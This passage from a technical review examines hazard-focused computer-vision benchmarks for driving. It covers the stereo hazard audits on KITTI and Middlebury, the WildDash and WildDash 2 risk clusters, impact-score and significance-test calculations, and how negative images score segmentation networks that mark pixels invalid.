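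The results support the experts' overall judgement better than they support any single checklist entry. KITTI has 101 outlines for 76 hazards, so most hazards have only one or two. If a third of the entries were harmless, the average could still be well above 1. To measure the harm of each hazard separately, testers need many labelled images per hazard, as with WildDash's impact scores for segmentation. The experiment also can't test the coverage gaps, because a hazard without an image has no error rate. Most of the hazards in these datasets involved exposure, texture or occlusion, so the result is weaker evidence about fog or sensor faults.

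Missing ground truth is a more serious problem for KITTI. Ground truth covers 45.7 percent of pixels in whole images and 45.6 percent in the random boxes, but only 37.4 percent in the outlined areas, so the loss depends on where the hazards are. The loss is smaller in Middlebury, whose makers measured depth by projecting light patterns onto the scene. Coverage there falls from 95.9 to 92.5 percent in the 2006 edition and from 96.9 to 91.2 percent in the 2014 edition.

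The pixels without ground truth are probably among the hardest, since a surface that causes problems for the laser scanner often causes problems for a stereo algorithm too. Suppose the outlined areas in KITTI contain 10,000 pixels, of which 3,740 have ground truth, and an algorithm gets 30 percent of those wrong. At the usual density, another 830 pixels would have ground truth. If the algorithm failed on all of them, its error rate would be 43 percent.

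The opposite error is also possible. If a laser beam passes through a window and measures the seat behind it, an algorithm that correctly reports the glass would lose points. Zendel and colleagues call the KITTI results much more erratic than the others and say that the missing ground truth drastically reduced the dataset's value for this experiment.

### Difficult frames and small test sets

In their second audit, in 2017, Zendel and colleagues compared whole frames instead of marked areas. They ran a newer set of algorithms on all five dataset groups and sorted the frames into five bins by the share of pixels with a disparity error above 4. Bins A to E cover shares of less than 5 percent, 5 to 10, 10 to 20, 20 to 50 and 50 to 100 percent. They sorted the frames separately for each algorithm because a frame's difficulty can vary between algorithms.

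For every algorithm and in every dataset group, a larger share of hazard frames than of all frames fell in the hard bins D and E, and a smaller share fell in A and B. The paper shows this in bar charts and doesn't report a significance test. It concludes that the marked cases are "evidently difficult independent of dataset or algorithm choice".

That conclusion is a little too strong, because the audit's selection rules favoured images where the hazard had a strong effect over a large area. A typical example of the same hazard might be much easier for an algorithm. Small hazards, however, can hardly affect a whole-frame score. The paper gives 1/64 of the image as an example of a sufficient size, and a hazard that size adds at most 1.6 percentage points to the error rate, even if the algorithm fails completely there. If frames with such small hazards end up in bin E, something else in the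 scene must be responsible. Zendel and colleagues recognise that the rest of the image can mask the effect of a small hazard and propose adding labels within the frames.

The researchers also tested whether a few hazard frames are enough to compare algorithms. Sintel has 1,064 frames with ground truth, and the analysts had picked 13 of them as hazard frames. For each algorithm, the researchers calculated the average error over 13 random frames, the 13 easiest and the 13 hazard frames, adding frames one at a time from the hardest to see how the average changed. According to the paper, the hazard frames separated the algorithms about as well as a similar number of random ones. The supplement repeats the comparison with 16 frames each from Freiburg and HCI and 13 each from KITTI and Middlebury.

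Choosing test frames by hazard is useful if annotation is expensive. A team that can afford ground truth for only 13 images loses little by choosing this way, and when an algorithm fails on a frame, the checklist entry suggests why. The paper also calls the challenging cases "a representative subset of the entire dataset". Their error rates can't be representative if they are harder than the rest. At most they preserve the differences between algorithms, so a carmaker can't use them to estimate how often a system will fail on ordinary roads. Thirteen frames are also too few to separate algorithms of similar quality. Zendel and colleagues themselves warn that a single test case per hazard doesn't give representative statistics.

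### Stereo networks in 2025 and 2026

The error rates from 2015 and 2017 are now mainly of historical interest because neural networks have since replaced nearly all the older methods. The 2017 experiment included one method with a neural network, MC-CNN, in a version that its developers had trained on KITTI images. Zama Ramirez, Tosi and colleagues (2025) write in *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on HR Depth from Images* that progress has steadily saturated KITTI, Middlebury 2014 and other popular benchmarks.

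Their competition used harder images, from a dataset called Booster that contains many transparent and reflective objects. Four teams reached the final of the stereo part, and the organisers added an existing network, CREStereo, for comparison. They scored pixels on transparent or mirror surfaces separately. The table gives the percentage of pixels with a disparity error above 2 and above 8 pixels. The last column divides the 8-pixel error rate on transparent or mirror surfaces by the rate for the whole image.

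| Entry | Above 2 px, glass and mirrors | Above 2 px, whole image | Above 8 px, glass and mirrors | Above 8 px, whole image | Ratio at 8 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRC-B | 42.5 | 25.5 | 14.2 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| Robot01-vRobotit | 45.2 | 30.0 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| NJUST-KMG | 50.3 | 22.6 | 16.3 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| weouibaguette | 52.3 | 19.3 | 23.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| CREStereo | 59.6 | 35.8 | 35.4 | 16.4 | 2.2 |

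The rates above 2 pixels look alarming partly because the images are 4,112 pixels wide. KITTI's are about 1,240 pixels wide, so an error of 8 pixels here corresponds to about 2.4 pixels there, which is close to the threshold used in 2015. At 8 pixels, the teams' networks get about 5 or 6 percent of all pixels wrong, but 14 to 24 percent of those on glass and mirrors. Their ratios are higher than any from 2015. However, glass and mirrors are among the worst hazards and the 2015 outlines included milder ones, so this doesn't prove that networks are more sensitive to hazards than the old algorithms were. Still, a low average error can hide a serious weakness. The team weouibaguette had the lowest error above 2 pixels over the whole image but the highest of the four teams on glass and mirrors.

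Results on KITTI look much better. *PhasorNet* (2026) reports an error of 4.95 percent in the reflective areas of KITTI 2012 for a network trained only on computer-generated images. Shiny cars are probably easier than mirrors and bottles, and KITTI's laser scanner may have missed the worst pixels. Research groups still compete on KITTI 2012's separate scores for reflective areas, and *STEREOFLOW* (2026) claims first place on several.

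*PromptStereo* (2026) reports that FoundationStereo, a large network meant to work on new scenes without further training, still performs poorly on reflective and transparent surfaces, while the paper's own network gives reasonable depths even on large mirrors. *Left-Right-Consistent Iterative Stereo Matching via Cross-Injection* (2026) shows further failures of FoundationStereo on glass, reflections, areas without texture and an image with lens flare. Both papers promote a rival or an improved version, and the examples in the second were chosen because its method makes a visible difference on them. The papers show that these failures occur but not how often.

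Surfaces with no texture remain very difficult. In *Disparity Estimation of Planar Reflective Surfaces Using Specular Reflections*, a 2026 paper on flat, shiny objects, three established networks typically failed on computer-generated examples without features to match. The test was extreme, and the networks had no extra training for it. *CogStereo* (2025) is based on the broader premise that stereo errors occur mostly in occluded, weakly textured and reflective areas, much the same hazards that the experts outlined in 2015.

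Apart from the image with lens flare, these results are about surfaces and occlusion. They provide little evidence of how well current networks perform with fog, hailstones or sensor faults.

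## Benchmarks that label each image by hazard and severity

Zendel's group built WildDash in 2018 to measure how much each kind of hazard degrades a segmentation algorithm's performance. Annotators rated each image none, low or high for each of ten groups of hazards, so testers can score an algorithm separately on, say, blurred and sharp images. In the first results, one network lost 47 percent of its score on badly overexposed images. WildDash 2, published in 2022, has more than 20 times as many images and includes a significance test for each drop in score. Some hazards are still very rare in it. The average image also contains hazards from nearly three of the ten groups, so it is often hard to tell which hazard caused an error.

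### From the checklist to ten risk clusters

Zendel and colleagues started from the generic checklist and defined the task as segmenting a single colour image of the road ahead, roughly as a driver or front passenger would see it. As they had done for stereo matching, they dropped most hazards that involve time and reworded the entries that fitted the task. The paper doesn't give the number of remaining entries, so readers can't work out WildDash's hazard coverage as they can for the stereo datasets.

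Ideally, a benchmark would score each entry separately. Zendel and colleagues say this wasn't practical because they could not find enough real images of every hazard, and because a visible effect often has several possible causes. For example, a car may look blurred because it moved during the exposure or because the camera was out of focus. They therefore merged hazards with similar effects into ten risk clusters.

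| Risk cluster | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Blur | Motion blur, poor focus, compression artefacts |
| Road covering | Snow, leaves, unusual markings and other changes to the road surface |
| Distortion | Visible lens distortion, for example from a wide-angle lens |
| Hood | The recording car's own bonnet or mirrors in the picture |
| Occlusion | Objects partly hidden by others or cut off by the edge of the image |
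| Overexposure | Areas that are too bright, glare, halos |
| Particles | Mist, fog, rain or snow in the air |
| Windscreen | Smudges, raindrops, wipers, reflections of the car's interior |
| Underexposure | Dark areas, twilight, night |
| Variations | Unusual examples of a class, such as one-of-a-kind cars |

WildDash calls the second cluster "coverage". The name "road covering" avoids confusion with hazard coverage.

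Merging hazards into clusters loses some detail. The particles cluster includes both dense fog, which can hide a whole junction, and a few snowflakes, which hide almost nothing. A benchmark can therefore have plenty of images in this cluster and still lack fog. Some hazards on the generic list also have no obvious cluster, such as a shop window that reflects the street, or sensor noise, though sensor noise does appear in a few of WildDash's negative images.

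### Choosing and labelling the images

The images come from YouTube dashcam videos that their owners had either released under an open licence or given individual permission to use. A video qualified if the camera faced forwards and it showed at least one hazardous situation, with some frames before and after. Zendel and colleagues picked about 1,800 frames with particular hazards in mind and tried to mix countries, seasons, road layouts and driving situations.

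They then labelled each frame for all ten clusters. They rated a hazard's severity "high" if it clearly affected large parts of the image or changed the appearance of people or vehicles, and "low" if it was present but did neither. A small reflection in the windscreen can therefore count as high severity if it falls on a pedestrian. That makes sense for safety, but the same label then covers both a small patch and a hazard that spoils the whole picture. The paper doesn't report how often two annotators agreed.

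Frames also have labels for the setting, such as city, motorway or tunnel, and for the road layout. Zendel and colleagues used these labels to choose a varied set of 70 positive test images with public ground truth and another 141 whose ground truth they keep secret so that developers can't tune a network to it. An annotation service drew the ground truth, and the researchers spent many more hours working on its quality.

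Because these images were chosen for their difficulty, an average score on them is a poor guide to performance on ordinary roads, as with the stereo hazard frames. The label "none" also applies to only one cluster at a time, so an image labelled "none" for blur may still be dark, foggy and seen through a dirty windscreen.

### Networks trained on other datasets

Zendel and colleagues trained three networks of the same design, the first on Cityscapes and the other two on Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street photographs from around the world. The second network was trained on about as many images as the first, and the third on all 18,000 public training images in Mapillary Vistas. The table shows each network's mIoU in percent.

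| Training images | Cityscapes | Mapillary Vistas | WildDash, public | WildDash, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 63.8 | 30.3 | 16.5 | 15.4 |
| Mapillary Vistas, part | 44.8 | 50.2 | 29.3 | 27.4 |
| Mapillary Vistas, all | 46.3 | 52.3 | 30.7 | 29.8 |

The network trained on Cityscapes scored about three quarters lower on the hidden WildDash images than on Cityscapes. Zendel and colleagues conclude that it can't cope with visual hazards effectively, but hazards probably explain only part of the drop. The same network scored 30.3 percent on Mapillary Vistas, which consists mainly of daytime scenes in clear weather. The drop from Cityscapes to Mapillary Vistas is about two thirds of the total, and much of it must come from unfamiliar places, vehicles and cameras.

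Labelling rules may have added to the losses. WildDash labels a three-wheeled auto rickshaw as a truck if it is mainly used to transport goods, and as a motorcycle otherwise. A network trained only on streets in Germany and neighbouring countries cannot have learned this rule, so it will lose points on rickshaws even in perfect light.

The variety of the training images mattered more than their number. Replacing Cityscapes with a similar number of Mapillary images raised the score on the hidden set from 15.4 to 27.4 percent. Using about six times as many Mapillary images added only another 2.4 points.

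### How to calculate the impact score

To see how a hazard affects an algorithm, the tester splits the images by severity label and calculates a score for each group. Call these scores $s_{none}$, $s_{low}$ and $s_{high}$. The impact score is

$$I = 1 - \frac{\min(s_{low},\, s_{high})}{\max(s_{none},\, s_{low})}.$$

A value of 0 means no loss, and 0.5 means the hazard halved performance. The low-severity group appears twice because Zendel and colleagues regard its images as borderline. These images may behave like those without the hazard or like those with a severe one.

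This is the formula on the WildDash website, except that the website subtracts 1 from the fraction and so reports losses as negative percentages. The 2018 paper swaps $s_{none}$ and $s_{high}$, which must be a misprint. If performance falls steadily from none to low to high, the printed version always gives 0, which would mean no impact even though the hazard has the effect predicted in the checklist. The website's version reproduces the published impact scores, apart from a difference of 0.01 for windscreen that rounding can explain.

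The next table gives the 2018 results for the network trained on all of Mapillary Vistas, as Zendel reprints them in his dissertation. The first three columns of numbers are mIoU in percent.

| Risk cluster | None | Low | High | Impact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 0.47 |
| Underexposure | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | 0.34 |
| Hood | 32.9 | 27.8 | 22.4 | 0.32 |
| Blur | 29.0 | 32.2 | 26.6 | 0.17 |
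| Distortion | 31.4 | 28.2 | 26.8 | 0.15 |
| Windscreen | 31.8 | 28.5 | 27.8 | 0.12 |
| Variations | 29.0 | 30.7 | 27.9 | 0.09 |
| Road covering | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 0.08 |
| Occlusion | 26.4 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 0.05 |
| Particles | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 0.03 |

For overexposure, the lower of $s_{low}$ and $s_{high}$ is 17.0 and the higher of $s_{none}$ and $s_{low}$ is 32.2, so the impact score is 1 − 17.0/32.2 = 0.47. The misprinted formula would give 1 − 23.5/23.5 = 0.

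The paper lists blur among the high-impact hazards, but about half of that impact depends on the odd result that slightly blurred images did better than sharp ones. Blur's impact score is 1 − 26.6/32.2 = 0.17, where 32.2 is the score for slightly blurred images. Comparing severe blur with no blur gives a loss of only 8 percent.

Occlusion needs its own scoring rule because the occluding vehicle is usually easy to recognise. For the occlusion cluster, the benchmark scores only people and vehicles and excludes the one with the largest area, which is normally the fully visible object in front.

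### Hazards that seem to improve the score

The network did better on heavily covered roads (32.8 percent) than on uncovered ones (31.0 percent). Snow or leaves are unlikely to help an algorithm, so the difference may be due to chance. Each cluster divides the 141 hidden images into three groups, some of which could be small. The paper doesn't give the group sizes, but it lists more high-severity images as a future goal. If 14 images had a heavily covered road, and scores varied from image to image with a standard deviation of 12 points, that group's average would have a standard error of 3.2 points, and a difference of 1.8 points would mean very little.

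Images with heavy road covering could also score higher because a smaller share of them contain another hazard, such as darkness. Suppose the network scores 35 percent by day and 20 percent at night, and heavy road covering lowers its score by two points. If 30 percent of the images without road covering show night scenes, their average is 30.5 percent. If only 10 percent of the images with heavy road covering show night scenes, their average is 33.5 percent before the two-point reduction and 31.5 percent after it. The covered roads would still look easier, even though the covering lowered the score.

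The setting can have the same effect. The network scored 19.6 percent in tunnels, the lowest for any setting, and 32.7 percent off-road, the highest. Zendel and colleagues attribute the poor result in tunnels to low light, large surfaces with little texture and a lack of tunnels in the training data. Only low light is underexposure, but all three lower the score of any group of dark images that includes tunnels. The high impact of a visible bonnet, which the paper doesn't discuss, could have a similar cause. A camera mounted far enough back to show the bonnet may also record more dirt and reflections on the windscreen.

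The formula makes chance differences look like losses. Since $s_{low}$ is in both the numerator and the denominator, the fraction can never exceed 1, and the impact score can never fall below 0. The website's note about setting positive impacts to zero is therefore unnecessary. For example, if a harmless hazard's three scores vary independently around 30 with a standard deviation of two points, the lower of two scores averages about 28.9 and the higher about 31.1, so the impact score averages about 0.07. In 2018, particles and occlusion scored less than that, and road covering and variations scored only slightly more.

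Zendel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that each hazard strongly affects performance. Their results support this for overexposure, underexposure and hood, where the score falls at each step in severity and the loss is large. For particles, they suspect that the cluster is too mixed, because it combines fog and heavy rain with light snowfall, and they said they planned to split it. WildDash 2 still has a single cluster for particles.

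### WildDash 2

The main weakness of the first version was its small groups, which Zendel and his co-authors set out to enlarge. WildDash 2 has 5,032 frames from dashcam videos recorded in more than 150 countries. Cityscapes has about as many finely labelled images. Over 2,000 of the WildDash 2 frames come from regions that older datasets neglected, such as Africa, the Middle East and Oceania. The team searched specifically for such regions and for difficult scenes, then labelled the severity of each hazard as before. They also made sure that no two frames directly overlap in what they show, so repeated views of the same foggy motorway can't inflate the count.

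Anyone with an approved account can use 4,256 of the frames and their ground truth for training. The other 776 form the benchmark, and 144 of those are negative images, which leaves 632 for measuring the effect of hazards. The next table shows how common each cluster is in the whole dataset. The last column is the high-severity share multiplied by 5,032, the total number of frames.

| Risk cluster | Low severity | High severity | Frames with high severity |
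|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 34.0% | 41.0% | about 2,060 |
| Hood | 16.3% | 18.9% | about 950 |
| Road covering | 16.0% | 10.6% | about 530 |
| Overexposure | 6.8% | 8.2% | about 410 |
| Underexposure | 5.7% | 6.7% | about 340 |
| Blur | 43.4% | 6.0% | about 300 |
| Windscreen | 33.3% | 4.1% | about 210 |
| Particles | 4.4% | 1.9% | about 100 |
| Variations | 5.2% | 0.5% | about 25 |
| Distortion | 9.4% | 0.1% | about 5 |

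Three clusters still have few images, for reasons given in the paper. The public videos contained no frames with strong lens distortion. The first WildDash included a few frames with artificial distortion, but the team left these out of the second version because they wanted only real images. Unusual vehicles and people are rare in traffic. Rain is common, but in a still image the drops are often invisible or sit on the windscreen, so many rainy scenes are counted under windscreen instead of particles. Neither cluster therefore measures how much rain the dataset contains.

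The benchmark has even fewer severe examples. If hazards are equally common in all parts of the dataset, the benchmark's 632 positive images include about 12 with severe particles, three with severe variations and at most one with severe distortion. The particles category combines fog, rain and snow, so 12 images are too few to conclude much about fog.

Adding up both severity columns for all ten clusters gives 272 percent, so an average frame contains about 2.7 hazard clusters. Hazards usually occur together here, and a larger dataset doesn't by itself make their effects easier to separate. To separate the effects of fog and darkness, a tester needs images of fog in daylight and of clear nights, not just more foggy images.

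### Losses of two networks in 2022

For the new benchmark, Zendel and his co-authors tested two versions of a panoptic segmentation network. They trained the first, mvd100, only on Mapillary Vistas. They made the second, mix150, by training mvd100 further on equal numbers of images from Mapillary Vistas and the public part of WildDash 2. The extra training raised PQ on the WildDash 2 benchmark from 37.6 to 42.2 percent and lowered it on Mapillary Vistas from 35.1 to 34.1 percent.

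The table gives each risk cluster's loss of PQ (the impact score as a percentage) and the p-value from a significance test.

| Risk cluster | Loss, mvd100 | p-value | Loss, mix150 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road covering | 46.6% | 0.0002 | 21.0% | 0.0008 |
| Particles | 30.0% | 0.0007 | 14.8% | 0.0595 |
| Windscreen | 28.7% | 0.0015 | 26.3% | 0.0028 |
| Underexposure | 28.4% | 0.0003 | 11.0% | 0.0057 |
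| Blur | 22.6% | 0.0028 | 15.5% | 0.0588 |
| Overexposure | 15.7% | 0.0060 | 6.7% | 0.0595 |
| Variations | 12.3% | 0.1502 | 6.1% | 0.1115 |
| Hood | 8.8% | 0.0694 | 6.3% | 0.0191 |
| Occlusion | 3.3% | 0.0202 | 2.6% | 0.1165 |
| Distortion | 0.0% | 0.0967 | 0.0% | 0.0914 |

The order of the hazards has changed a great deal since 2018. Particles had the lowest impact score then but the second-highest loss for mvd100 here. The loss for road covering rose from 8 percent to almost half, while the loss for overexposure fell from 47 to 16 percent. The networks and the type of score also differ, so the change can't all be attributed to the small groups of 2018. Still, a carmaker shouldn't treat either list as a general ranking of hazards.

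The formula gives exactly 0 for distortion only if the score falls neither from no distortion to low distortion nor from low to high. At most a handful of the images are severely distorted, too few to test the second comparison well, so the zero doesn't show that distortion is harmless.

Training on WildDash 2 images reduced the loss for every cluster except distortion, and more than halved it for road covering, particles, underexposure, overexposure and variations. This shows that mix150 is more robust on this benchmark. Zendel and his co-authors take it as proof that mix150 is more robust in general, but the extra training images came from the same kind of dashcam video as the test images, and the same team chose both, so the network may also have learned how such videos look. The loss for windscreen fell only from 28.7 to 26.3 percent, which suggests that some hazards need more than a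 few thousand additional images. Only about 4 percent of the dataset has a severe windscreen problem.

### The Mann-Whitney test

The p-values come from the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether scores in one group of images tend to be lower than in another. Unlike the Wilcoxon test in the stereo experiment, it doesn't need pairs of values from the same image, and there are no such pairs here because no image is in both the blurred and sharp groups. It also doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve.

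According to the WildDash website, the benchmark calculates a score for each image and then averages the scores, instead of adding up the pixels of all images first. Each image therefore counts as one test case, whether it shows an empty road or a crowded market.

The tester puts the images of both groups in order from the lowest score to the highest and numbers them. If $R$ is the sum of the ranks of the $n_1$ images with the hazard, then

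$$U = R - \frac{n_1(n_1+1)}{2}.$$

$U$ is also the number of pairs, with one image from each group, in which the image with the hazard scores higher. If the hazard made no difference, this would happen in about half the pairs.

For example, four foggy images might have PQ scores of 20, 25, 31 and 36 percent, and five clear ones 28, 33, 38, 41 and 45 percent. The foggy images have ranks 1, 2, 4 and 6, which add up to 13, so $U$ is 13 − 10 = 3. The foggy image scores higher in only 3 of the 20 foggy-clear pairs, far fewer than the 10 expected by chance.

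The p-value is the probability of a $U$ at least this far from 10 in either direction if fog made no difference. There are 126 ways to choose four ranks out of nine. In seven of them $U$ is 3 or less, and in another seven it is 17 or more, so the p-value is 14/126 = 0.11. This is above the usual limit of 0.05, so the difference, though large, is not significant.

For larger groups, the tester can use the approximation

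$$z = \frac{U - n_1 n_2/2}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2 (n_1+n_2+1)/12}},$$

where $n_2$ is the number of images without the hazard. With 40 foggy and 50 clear images and the same share of wins for fog, $U$ is 300 and $z$ is −5.7. The p-value is then far below 0.0001.

This is why larger losses in the table don't always have lower p-values. Occlusion reduces mvd100's performance by only 3.3 percent, with a p-value of 0.02, because hundreds of benchmark images contain severe occlusion. Variations reduce it by 12.3 percent, with a p-value of 0.15, and the benchmark probably has only about three severe cases. The larger loss may well be real, but there are too few images to confirm it.

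A p-value below 0.05 is not enough to trust the calculated impact, although Zendel and his co-authors write that it is. A low p-value shows that the two groups of images differ, but the hazard need not be the cause. If foggy images are often dark too, the test will find a difference even for a network that fog doesn't affect. The test also doesn't check the size of the loss. The impact score uses the most unfavourable combination of three groups, while the paper's example of the test compares only two: images with high severity and images without the hazard.

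### Ten tests at once

With ten tests, some hazards can seem significant by chance. If no hazard had any effect and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 percent. The paper's p-values are not corrected for this.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so a hazard counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.005. For mvd100, seven clusters have p-values below 0.05, and five of them are also below 0.005: road covering, underexposure, particles, windscreen and blur. For mix150, the number falls from four to two, road covering and windscreen.

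The Holm correction gives the same protection against false alarms but is a little less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, then 0.05/8, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. For mvd100, overexposure has the sixth-smallest p-value, 0.0060, which is below the limit of 0.05/5 = 0.01. Occlusion, the next cluster, fails, so six clusters remain significant. For mix150, underexposure also passes, which brings the total to three.

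Hood isn't significant for mvd100 under any of these rules, because its p-value is 0.0694. The paper's statistics section leaves hood out of the list of significant hazards, but its results section counts every hazard except distortion and variations as clearly significant. The results section's claim is wrong for the average over all classes, though the paper mentions that hood has a significant effect on the class for the recording car itself, which partly explains the inconsistency.

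The paper also interprets mix150's higher p-values as a sign that this network generalises better, but its lower losses are better evidence. A p-value above 0.05 means that there was too little evidence of a difference, which can happen with few images even when the difference is large. Blur and particles each still reduce mix150's performance by about 15 percent, with p-values just above 0.05.

### Scores since then

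The networks of 2018 and 2022 are now of historical interest, but few scores broken down by hazard are available for newer ones. The undated WildDash panoptic leaderboard lists three entries, probably from around 2020. The second version of WildDash had its beta release in June 2020, according to its changelog, and one of the three entries has RVC in its name, which the Robust Vision Challenge 2020 required teams to add to the names of their methods.

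The PQ scores on the leaderboard are probably not comparable with those in the 2022 paper. The best leaderboard entry has a PQ of 32.4 percent on the positive images, compared with 37.6 and 42.2 percent in the paper. Segmentation quality, the mean IoU of matched segments, is 37.0 percent on the leaderboard and over 75 percent in the paper. A match needs an IoU above 0.5, so the average over real matches can't be as low as 37 percent. The leaderboard presumably counts classes without any match as zero.

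The losses by hazard are more useful, because each one compares an algorithm with itself. The three entries lose 39, 39 and 33 percent to the windscreen hazard, which is the largest loss for two of them. The other loses slightly more to particles, at 42 percent. Road covering lowers their scores by 9 to 23 percent, far less than the 46.6 percent loss for mvd100. Judging by its name, one of the entries seems to be the same type of network as mvd100, trained on the same data, but it loses 18 percent. The choice of classes could explain part of the difference, because the 2022 paper includes road markings, which snow hides completely, while the website lists guard rails instead.

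Other published scores for the first WildDash do not include losses by hazard. Wizwand's *Semantic Segmentation on WildDash 1*, a web page that collects published results, lists an mIoU of 69.7 percent for a network from February 2022. On the same page, the HRNet network design reached 30.1 percent after training on Cityscapes and 55.2 percent after training on Mapillary Vistas. These scores may not come from the same images as the 2018 scores, but they also show a large gain from more varied training data.

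Researchers still use WildDash as a general test of robustness. *Knowledge Distillation for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes a method for training one network on several datasets with different classes. It reports large and consistent gains on WildDash but none on Mapillary Vistas. The paper calls the gains unsurprising, since the networks had trained on several diverse datasets and WildDash is designed to measure how well a network copes with new conditions. The paper also evaluates networks for off-road driving, but it reports finding no equivalent of WildDash for that domain, so it tests them on images from the same dataset as the training data.

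## Images on which a system should decline to answer

If a damaged camera delivers an image of pure noise, a segmentation algorithm that labels the noise as road is more dangerous than one that reports a fault. WildDash tests for this with negative images, 15 in the first version and 144 in WildDash 2. Networks have scored poorly on them, but the scores combine two abilities, labelling what is still recognisable and not labelling the rest. Other benchmarks place an unknown object, such as a sheep, in an otherwise normal street. By 2026, the best methods found most of these objects with few false alarms on an established benchmark, but they did much worse on unfamiliar roads.

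### Why ordinary scores reward guessing

Like PQ, the scores of benchmarks such as Cityscapes leave out void pixels, including those that fit no class. Zendel and colleagues point out that an image made up only of such pixels is therefore never evaluated. An algorithm could label an aquarium as a pavement full of pedestrians without lowering its score. When Zendel's team built WildDash, it found no sign that any benchmark it had reviewed scored true negative cases. In *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (2025), Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues still write that driving datasets for semantic segmentation ignore all pixels outside the training classes.

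A guess in an unlabelled region costs nothing. In a labelled region a wrong guess does have a price, but usually a small one. Suppose an algorithm is unsure whether a pixel shows a car. If it answers "invalid" and the pixel does show a car, the pixel counts as missed. If it answers "car" and is right, the IoU of the car class rises by $1/U$, where $U$ is the number of pixels in the denominator of the IoU. If it is wrong, the class gets one more false positive and its IoU falls by about $IoU/U$. With a probability $p$ of being right, guessing raises the expected score of the class when

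$$p > \frac{IoU}{1+IoU}.$$

For a class with an IoU of 0.5, guessing raises the score on average if more than one third of the guesses are correct, so an algorithm gains even if it is wrong six times out of ten. Less accurate guesses lower the score, so Zendel's claim that a guess can only improve the result isn't quite true, but it is close enough to explain why developers have little reason to build a network that declines to answer.

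### The negative images

The 15 negative images of the first WildDash belong to three groups of five.

| Altered street scenes | Noise and abstract images | Out-of-scope scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Red and blue channels switched | Close-up of a white wall | Nothing but sky and clouds |
| Black and white | Digital reception noise | Close-up of an anthill |
| Upside down | Analogue reception noise | Indoor group photo |
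| Colours inverted | Black image with an error message | Aquarium |
| Cut up and rearranged | Black image with sensor noise | Abstract road scene with toys |

A real car's camera could produce many of these images. A loose cable can cause reception noise, and a mechanic can mount a camera upside down. A car is unlikely to photograph an aquarium while driving, but the image still tests whether an algorithm can detect that nothing in it resembles the training data.

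WildDash 2 adds pictures taken from drones, abstract paintings of driving scenes, large image errors and scenes unrelated to driving, such as an indoor volleyball match. Negative images make up 19 percent of its benchmark, up from 10 percent in the first version.

### Two ways to score a refusal

Where part of a negative image has a legitimate label, the 2018 rule of Zendel and colleagues accepts either that label or "invalid" as correct. They rejected the more obvious rule of accepting only "invalid" because many negative images still contain things with a clear label. A road is still a road when the picture is upside down, so an algorithm that recognises it has not made an error. The picture of clouds consists entirely of an ordinary class, sky.

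An algorithm that has learned that sky is usually at the top of an image and road at the bottom can confuse the two in parts of an upside-down street image.

| What the pixels show | Number | Labelled correctly | Labelled wrongly | Marked invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 50 | 20 | 20 as sky | 10 |
| Sky | 40 | 20 | 10 as road | 10 |
| Car | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An ordinary benchmark would treat the invalid pixels as missed. The IoU would be 20/60 = 0.33 for both road and sky and 0 for car, which gives an mIoU of 0.22. If the benchmark counts each invalid pixel as correctly labelled, the IoU rises to 30/60 = 0.5 for both road and sky and 1 for car, and the mIoU rises to 0.67. If the algorithm had also marked the 30 wrongly labelled pixels as invalid, it would have scored 1.

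Panoptic segmentation needs a different rule because it scores whole objects. For WildDash 2, annotators give negative images a best-effort ground truth by labelling whatever the list of classes can describe. If a predicted object matches one in this ground truth under the usual PQ rule, the benchmark keeps it and marks any other prediction that overlaps the real object as invalid. Pixels flagged as invalid then receive the best-effort label, which improves the score. Unlabelled areas also count in negative images, unlike in the rest of the benchmark.

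Suppose a volleyball player covers 100 pixels, and a network labels 70 of them as a person and 30 as a pole. The person has an IoU of 0.7 and counts as a match. The benchmark then changes the 30 pole pixels to invalid and then to "person", so the network loses no points. This assumes that the benchmark applies the steps in the order given in the paper, which describes them only briefly. If the network had labelled only 45 pixels as a person, there would be no match, and the benchmark would not correct the other pixels. The network also loses points if it labels the floor of the hall as road, but not if it marks the floor as invalid.

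Both rules have the same loophole. A program that answers "invalid" for every pixel of every image gets a perfect score on the negative images and 0 on the positive ones. The negative score therefore means little without the positive score, and averaging the two hides the problem. If a benchmark averaged the scores over all 776 test images of WildDash 2, 144 of which are negative, this program would score 19 percent. It would help if benchmarks also reported how many pixels a system marks as invalid on positive images, since a cautious system and an inaccurate one can have the same score there.

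### Results of 2018 and 2022

The table shows the results for the three networks from 2018 and the two from 2022. The first three rows give mIoU and the last two give PQ, so scores can't be compared between the two groups.

| Network | Regular benchmark score | Score on negative images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Cityscapes | 15.4% | 7.2% |
| Trained on part of Mapillary Vistas | 27.4% | 12.9% |
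| Trained on all of Mapillary Vistas | 29.8% | 27.4% |
| mvd100 | 37.6% | 17.1% |
| mix150 | 42.2% | 21.1% |

All five scores are far below the 100 percent that a program would get by refusing everything. The 2018 networks probably had no way to refuse, so their low scores don't prove that they estimated their own reliability poorly. They were trained only on the classes that the benchmark evaluates, and Zendel and colleagues mention suppressing uncertain labels only as something a system could do. If so, the networks' points must have come from legitimate labels, such as a car recognised in a black-and-white image, and they couldn't have earned any on an image of pure noise.

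The extra training images raised the score on the 15 images from 12.9 to 27.4 percent, but the regular score by only 2.4 points. If the benchmark averages the scores of single images, as the WildDash website describes, one perfect image adds 6.7 points, so two or three images could account for the whole increase. More varied training may well help a network recognise a street in odd colours, but a network can be robust in this way without being able to detect when it should decline to answer.

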